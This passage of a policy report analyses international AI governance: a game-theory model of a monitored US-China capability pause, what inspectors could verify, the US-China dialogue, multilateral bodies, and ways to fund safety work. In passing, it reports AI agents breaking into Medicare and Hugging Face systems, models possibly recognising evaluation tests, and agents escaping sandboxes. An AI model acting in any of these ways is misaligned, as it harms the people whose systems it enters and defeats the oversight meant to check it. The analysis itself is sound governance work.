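Suppose both countries pause capability research, continue safety research and pay for monitoring. If one secretly resumes, the other must find out and restart before it loses its position. In Gan's main example, both countries face the same four payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 for a country that advances secretly and gets no response
- 1.0 each if both race
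- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances

A country that cheats and is caught in time falls back to the racing payoff of 1.0. If m is the average number of findings that monitors would make per month of cheating, and the response window is w months, then:

chance of catching a cheat in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once m × w reaches ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)], or 0.383, which corresponds to only a 32% chance of detection. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, and neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. This limits m to 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window of 6.89 months. If countries have less time than that to respond, enough monitoring to deter cheating would reduce their payoffs by more than the agreement adds.

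The window shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves, because companies keep installing chips. In the model, total computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
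| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | No |

By month 18.9, the window shrinks to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because cooperation would then be worth more. Installing new chips shrinks the window, so an agreement that also limited installation would slow the decline.

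Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the 6.89 months isn't a forecast. The example also holds the leader's temptation to cheat constant by assuming that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that time also shrinks with compute, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, the agreement couldn't start unless the monitoring cost fell.

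The example treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, which is also debatable. In the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day and met no response for 36 months would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, in month 39.6. The critical window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for an attack.

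The result that the window shrinks is more general than any of the dates, and it is a problem for long pauses. Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is more than three times as long as the main example allows, so the two countries would need much cheaper monitoring, limits on chips, or regular renegotiation.

### Is mutual restraint rational?

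In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the law and security journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Gan's model supports this only if there is enough monitoring and each country expects the other to keep the agreement. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Even with enough monitoring, racing is still rational for a country that doesn't expect the other to comply.

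*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with the same two countries and finds that they would sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsen the outcome in Root's models. Cooperation becomes possible once the models include dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control. Root therefore disagrees with Martin and Kelly largely about how much governments fear those dangers compared with losing the race.

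However, greater fear of a race doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulations, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting, in which case its threat to restart won't deter cheating. Under that assumption, an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after some safety research has made a race less deadly.

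RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* argues that fear partly deters cheating that would endanger the cheating country as well as others, but that only detection can deter cheating to reach AGI first. Because there is less time to punish cheating as AGI gets closer, RAND recommends agreeing early on rewards and penalties that would apply after AGI arrives. Such promises would be hard to believe, since a country that reached AGI first might be strong enough to ignore them.

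### What inspectors could check

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected an agreement with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His objection is stronger at some stages of a model's life than at others.

| Stage | What inspectors could check | What they can't yet check reliably |
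|---|---|---|
| Chips | The number of chips in declared data centres | Hidden sites and computing power rented abroad |
| Training runs | Records of runs in audited data centres | Whether a run serves safety or capabilities, without exposing secrets |
| Evaluations | A declared model's results on agreed tests | Whether the model recognised the tests, or a stronger model exists |
| Deployment | The behaviour of services open to the public | Secret internal or military use, and private copies of open weights |
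| Retirement | Whether a public service has ended | Whether every copy of the weights is gone |

Verification is easiest to start with chips, because they are physical objects and frontier training needs many of them. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, inspectors would count chips, and training would be allowed only in audited data centres. A count inside one country isn't enough, because it would miss chips that customers there use remotely in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted such use of advanced chips by Chinese customers.

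Software is harder to inspect because an inspector who could read the code and weights might learn enough to copy the model, and a government would worry about revealing military secrets. Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and staff, so it leaves out these risks, which may be the largest objection to inspections. RAND suggests hardware that could confirm a fact about a training run without revealing the rest. Until engineers have shown that such hardware withstands tampering by a government, countries would have to accept either some exposure of their secrets or some doubt about whether others are complying.

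Imperfect verification can still deter cheating, though. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Sacks's objection is stronger for a country that wants to prevent cheating altogether, because about two thirds of attempts would still succeed at that detection rate.

A government also has to know what its own companies are doing. RAND argues that a state without a clear view of its AI industry can't prove that it is complying, and that domestic registers of computing power, audits and incident reports are therefore part of international security. OpenAI's security team, for example, recorded the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, so in June the US government could hardly have assured Australia that no American agent had entered its systems.

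### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in the United States in September 2026, which *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called candid and constructive. A few days later, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

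War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the new US-China dialogue to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps that made accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The dialogue likewise has no means of verification or enforcement, but it could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack.

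The channel will work only if both sides know when to use it. A Chinese commentary, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested at least three subjects for the November meeting. The first is what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is agreeing which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to report one. The third is making AI governance part of wider exchanges between the two countries, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

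Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The understanding also does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

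It is unclear whether the dialogue took place by the end of November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. Three days before that, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still expected the meeting and proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a modest first subject for an agreement, because many companies already test their models and neither country would have to stop its research. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers a treaty to limit AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

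### A few leading states or many

The case for a small agreement is strongest for frontier training. Few countries have enough chips for it, two governments can negotiate faster than 190, and small agreements are more stable in theory. If the United States and China restrained their developers, those limits would cover most of the companies that could build the most dangerous new models. Waiting for every country to join would delay this protection and let any reluctant government demand concessions.

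However, an agreement between only two countries becomes weaker with time. During a long pause, developers elsewhere would keep learning from what the leaders had already published. They would need more chips to overtake the leaders, but investors might be eager to fund them if the two largest competitors had stopped. Companies could also move researchers or training runs abroad. The two countries would then face the same problem with a third country that they had faced with each other.

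Wide membership matters from the start for measures that depend on the least careful participant, such as protecting weights or stopping the misuse of open models. It also matters for incident reports, because an AI agent can enter a computer in any country. A reporting channel between the United States and China wouldn't have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. Reporting duties are easier to extend to many countries than a pause, because they cost little and don't require any country to give up a technological lead.

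The leading states could begin with limits on frontier training and use trade to bring in others. For example, they could sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. But the buyers might see this as an attempt by two great powers to keep their lead. They would have more reason to accept if they had a say in the rules and received something in return, such as access to safety tests or help with inspections. RAND similarly advises a country that can readily accept oversight to help a rival that finds it burdensome, because an agreement is possible only if the more reluctant one accepts it.

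## International bodies, funding and who should pay

Countries haven't agreed to limit frontier AI, but international bodies already supply some of what an agreement would need, including a shared view of the risks and common ways to test models. This work is fairly cheap and binds nobody, which probably explains why governments could agree on it. Inspections and independent research on frontier models would need steady funding, and people disagree about whether it should come from all countries, the richest countries or AI companies.

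### What international bodies supply now

| Kind of good | Body or process | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | International AI Safety Report | Summarise the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI | Editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Shared assessment | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess the evidence on AI for all UN members | First report in July 2026 |
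| Research priorities | International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore organises | Agree on the most urgent research problems | *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 and 2026 |
| Joint testing | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Help government institutes test models in comparable ways | Joint tests and shared methods |
| Incident data | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Collect reports of AI incidents | Public database |
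| Political dialogue | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring all governments together to discuss AI | First meeting in Geneva in July 2026 |

The two assessments overlap, but the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, which created the panel and the Global Dialogue in the same resolution. A government that distrusts the International AI Safety Report because it grew out of a British summit may accept the panel's findings more readily. Both assessments have trouble keeping up with events. For example, the report's 2026 edition appeared five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

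Singapore held its second scientific exchange in May 2026 and published the results in July. Contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* included staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry. The report sorts research problems by policy area, such as cyber misuse, child safety and open-weight models. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The main report is explicitly "not a policy document". It can help a ministry or a foundation choose research projects, but it comes with no money to pay for them.

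The testing network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States helped to set up in 2024. It links existing national institutes, so each government pays mainly for its own staff and computers. This arrangement is easy to start, but a country without an institute gets less from it. In Paris in November 2026, several governments and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would turn findings that now circulate among a few institutes into a public good, which could benefit countries that only want the results.

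*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses OECD data to show that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater press interest. For the same reason, Australia couldn't have learned of the Medicare breach from the monitor before OpenAI disclosed it.

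None of these bodies can order a developer to stop a training run, enter a data centre, see a model's weights without permission or fine anyone. The European Commission can fine a developer and order it to withdraw a model, but only for the European market. The international bodies also have no duty to fund safety research that the market undersupplies. They mostly supply information, which is the easiest part of AI safety to share.

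### Four models for new institutions

In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* listed the tasks that countries might need to carry out together and grouped them into four possible institutions. Existing bodies could also take on these roles. The last column of the table shows the closest equivalent to each institution in late 2026.

| Institution | Task | Precedents | Main difficulty | Closest equivalent |
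|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel, IPCC | Little research to draw on, and political pressure | The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the civil aviation body ICAO | Persuading countries to join and keeping standards current | None |
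| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | The vaccine alliance Gavi and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | The same models can help and harm | China's new cooperation organisation, in part |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out large-scale safety research | CERN and ITER | Access to models, and taking researchers away from companies | National institutes, in part |

The fuel bank offers countries a reserve of nuclear fuel so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. A Frontier AI Collaborative could follow this precedent by running a model on its own servers and letting member countries use it, perhaps on condition that they follow common safety rules. It would have to keep the weights secure and watch for misuse, as a company does. Many members would also need better internet connections, computers and training to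 benefit much from access.

The governance organisation would probably need more members over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. The organisation might begin with the few countries able to build a dangerous model, but many others could soon be able to build one too. It would then need either many more inspectors or much better defences against misuse.

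The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 proposed that governments, philanthropists and companies pay into global funds for independent research on AI safety and verification, a simpler arrangement than a new laboratory. They wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research. A fund can support teams in many countries without moving them to one place, and it can drop a project that isn't working. However, its researchers would face the same obstacle as the AI Safety Project, because a grant doesn't oblige a company to let anyone study its best model. The funds would be more useful if grants came with access to models.

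### The agency that Finland and Norway proposed

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, had joined by then. The president of the European Commission also signed.

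The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

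Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would have a harder job because it couldn't weigh or seal a model as inspectors do with uranium. Giving it the power to convene states would be easier and might still be valuable. If an agency had held that power in August 2026, OpenAI's announcement that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra might have triggered an emergency meeting. But the signatories set no thresholds, and companies currently define their own.

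Stubb would prefer a body within the UN but is open to other arrangements, so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* interprets this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20, smaller groups of large economies, would take up the proposal. Going through them would be quicker, but most governments belong to neither.

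Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Without the United States and China, an agency would have no access to most frontier developers. It could still set standards and train evaluators, and its members could use their markets to pressure companies.

### The Paris Call

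France held its own meeting on 9 November. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four people from civil society. The companies' signatures are an advance on the September appeal, which only set out what governments wanted from companies.

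The developers promised to publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limits and risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and to build in ways to shut them down. The signatories also want better early warnings and incident reports, and will consider a special mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. The promise on liability could matter most, because a victim abroad often doesn't know which court to use or which law applies.

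The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power. The legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau doesn't object to its contents, but he argues in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that voluntary standards have already failed and that nothing will change without regulators to follow up.

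The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the sensitive subject of verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy leaves it out. Neither version provides for inspectors, so the difference has no practical effect yet. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, so it may take the subject further.

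### China's cooperation organisation

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent organisation based in Shanghai, and its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. It aims to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

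President Xi presented WAICO as a response to the wishes of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The day after the signing, he also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, mostly treats AI itself as the public good. Its *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes WAICO as a step towards making AI "an international public good that benefits all". More access to AI doesn't automatically make it safer, but trained officials and engineers could help a country protect its hospitals or investigate an incident.

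WAICO could coexist with the body that Stubb and Støre want. Kazakhstan's president signed their appeal and also praised WAICO, so at least one government sees no contradiction. The danger is that a developer or government could choose whichever organisation had the weaker requirements. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led an expert group for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. In 2025 they already considered AI governance fragmented and recommended a system centred on the UN. WAICO and the proposed body could avoid some duplication by using the same format for incident reports and accepting each other's test results.

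### Five ways to pay

Under **assessed contributions**, each member owes a set share of the organisation's budget. The UN divides its regular budget mainly according to national income, so the United States owes 22%, China about 20% and the poorest countries 0.001% each. If an AI agency cost $500 million a year and used the same scale, the United States would pay $110 million, China about $100 million and one of the poorest countries $5,000. Assessed contributions suit services that have to continue every year whether or not AI is in the news, such as scientific assessments, an incident desk and inspections. Members that don't pay are easy to identify, but a large member can still cripple the organisation by paying late or leaving.

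**Voluntary funds** are quicker to set up because they need only a few willing donors. The UN Secretary-General has given the General Assembly a report on voluntary ways to finance AI training and other help for countries that lack expertise. Voluntary funding suits this work, since a donor can pay for one country's first evaluators without waiting for 190 governments. It can also pay for research where one success would benefit everybody. But the smallpox programme nearly failed for lack of contributions, which suggests that essential work shouldn't depend on voluntary funding.

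A **levy on developers** could raise far more. The *Singapore Consensus* predicts that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies. If investment were $500 billion, a 1% levy would raise $5 billion. That is 50 times McAleese's estimate of what the world spent on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, but only about 0.017% of US GDP. A levy would be a good way to fund evaluations and inspections, which are needed because of what developers do, and research that no single developer would pay for.

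No international body can collect such a levy, so national governments would have to do it. Developers might move to avoid it, unless governments charged every company that sold AI in their markets, wherever it was based. Governments could tax computing power, which is fairly easy to measure, but a careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one that trained a model of the same size. The tax would also apply to safety research unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would tempt companies to relabel other work as safety research.

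**Mutual insurance** makes developers pay for each other's accidents through an insurer they jointly own. A law could require all developers to join and the insurer to spend part of the premiums on research. Suppose a better way of containing agents would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of three developers $30 million in claims. None would pay for it alone, but the insurer would, because it would save $90 million. Mutual insurance works best for accidents that happen often enough for an insurer to estimate their cost, such as agents breaking into other companies' networks. It couldn't cover a worldwide catastrophe, which would bankrupt the insurer. The law would also have to stop members from keeping the research secret from developers outside the group.

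Developers can also contribute in kind. A government could require them to **release small research models** trained with the same methods as their large ones. Outside scientists could then study and retrain these models without asking a company's permission. A small enough model would be of little use to an attacker and would cost a frontier developer very little to train. Small models suit basic research into how models work and why training sometimes goes wrong, but some failures appear only in the largest models. Releasing a small model could also reveal training methods that help a rival more than they help safety. Researchers would still need salaries and computers, so the requirement couldn't replace a research fund.

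### What a fair division would be

The 1992 UN climate convention divides burdens by a principle called common but differentiated responsibilities. All countries should protect the climate, but their duties differ because they differ in wealth and in how much they have contributed to the problem. Applied to AI, the principle might require every country to secure its own networks and report serious incidents, while the countries where companies build frontier models would also have to supervise training and pay most of the shared costs. The United States and China would pay the most whether shares were based on who creates the risk or on who can best afford to reduce it.

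The climate convention also shows how such a rule can go wrong. It put countries into fixed groups, with China among the developing ones, and governments argued about this for decades as China's emissions grew. AI changes faster than energy systems, so a fixed list would go out of date even sooner. A formula based on each country's current share of frontier computing power or AI revenue would adjust automatically, though governments would argue about how to measure those shares.

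Poorer countries also have reason to fear that safety rules would slow their development. Where less than a tenth of the population uses AI, a government may worry more about being left behind than about a catastrophe that might never happen. Testing costs that OpenAI would hardly notice could ruin a start-up in Nairobi, and a rule against releasing open weights would most hurt people who can't afford a closed service. The September appeal acknowledges this concern by calling on governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries".

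A rule can avoid much of this harm by applying only to frontier models, which almost no company in a poorer country is trying to build. Safety can also help development. The *Singapore Consensus* names concerns about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so a hospital or bank that can trust a test result may start using AI earlier. Open weights remain a problem. If governments decided that a capable model was too dangerous to publish, poorer countries would lose a free tool for everyone's safety, and cheap access to a supervised version would be reasonable compensation.

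The concentration of chips in a few countries makes these disputes more bitter. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia reported that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market by the end of its 2026 financial year. Xi objects to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above others'. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that such controls haven't effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. A country that has just lost access to chips will probably suspect that the next safety rule has the same purpose as the export controls.

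A government can benefit from safety work without its own frontier data centre, but it needs someone it trusts to tell it whether a model is safe. Several countries could share an evaluation centre for much less than each would spend building its own. Rich countries could pay for the centre's computers, and the members could jointly choose its staff so that the donors don't control the results.

Some governments will still object that international rules interfere with their sovereignty. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk after the Paris meeting but said that countries might take different approaches to monitoring models. Different approaches are compatible with a common minimum standard, as long as each country can decide how to meet it. A country without any say over foreign developers has limited sovereignty in practice. Australia's own laws, for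 example, didn't help it find out about the Medicare breach. An international right to be warned promptly would probably give a small or medium-sized country more control over its own affairs than it took away.

### When everyone is responsible

Critics object that calling AI safety a global public good helps the companies that create the danger escape blame. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that politicians are losing control of companies and mistake this for losing control of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he warns that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, during which companies could carry on as before. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and believes prison sentences for executives or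 fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

The wording of the Paris Call partly supports this criticism. Its signatories call the protection of citizens "our collective responsibility" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A company could quote either statement after an accident. But the signatories also agreed that each participant's responsibility depends on its role, and they gave developers particular duties, though they set no penalty for ignoring them.

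But the theory of public goods doesn't require the beneficiaries to pay, since Samuelson's condition leaves that question open. Under the polluter-pays principle, which many countries apply to environmental damage, whoever creates a danger bears its cost. Economists would set a developer's charge equal to the expected harm it adds for other people:

charge = (joint risk with the developer − joint risk without it) × damage to others

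In the earlier example, two careful developers each have a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 10% risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost other people $100 billion. The joint risk is 11.8% with the careless developer and 2.0% without it, so the careless developer would owe the difference times $100 billion, or about $9.8 billion a year. Each careful developer would owe about $0.9 billion. If the careless developer halved its risk, its bill would fall to $4.9 billion, so it would have a strong reason to spend money on safety. A levy on revenue could raise the same total by charging three companies of equal size $3.9 billion each, but the careless one would not lower its bill by becoming more careful.

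Nobody can measure these risks precisely enough to bill developers for them. As a rough substitute, a government could charge all frontier developers a basic levy, with large surcharges for failed audits, unreported incidents and agents that escape their sandboxes. It would also need minimum standards, because otherwise a rich company could pay the charges and keep endangering people.

Spielkamp is right that governments needn't wait for a treaty before they hold companies liable. But existing law has gaps. The Medicare breach apparently broke no Australian law, and a country can't easily prosecute executives who live abroad. National enforcement and international cooperation would therefore help each other, and cooperation could start with the promise in the Paris Call to clarify liability for cross-border harm.

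A polluter-pays rule would leave some costs uncovered. Investigators may never find the person who misused a downloaded model, and a developer may have gone bankrupt by the time its old model does harm. A levy collected in advance could cover those cases. Governments would have to pay for the rest from general taxes, including repairs to old hospital software that was easy to attack long before anyone used AI to do it.
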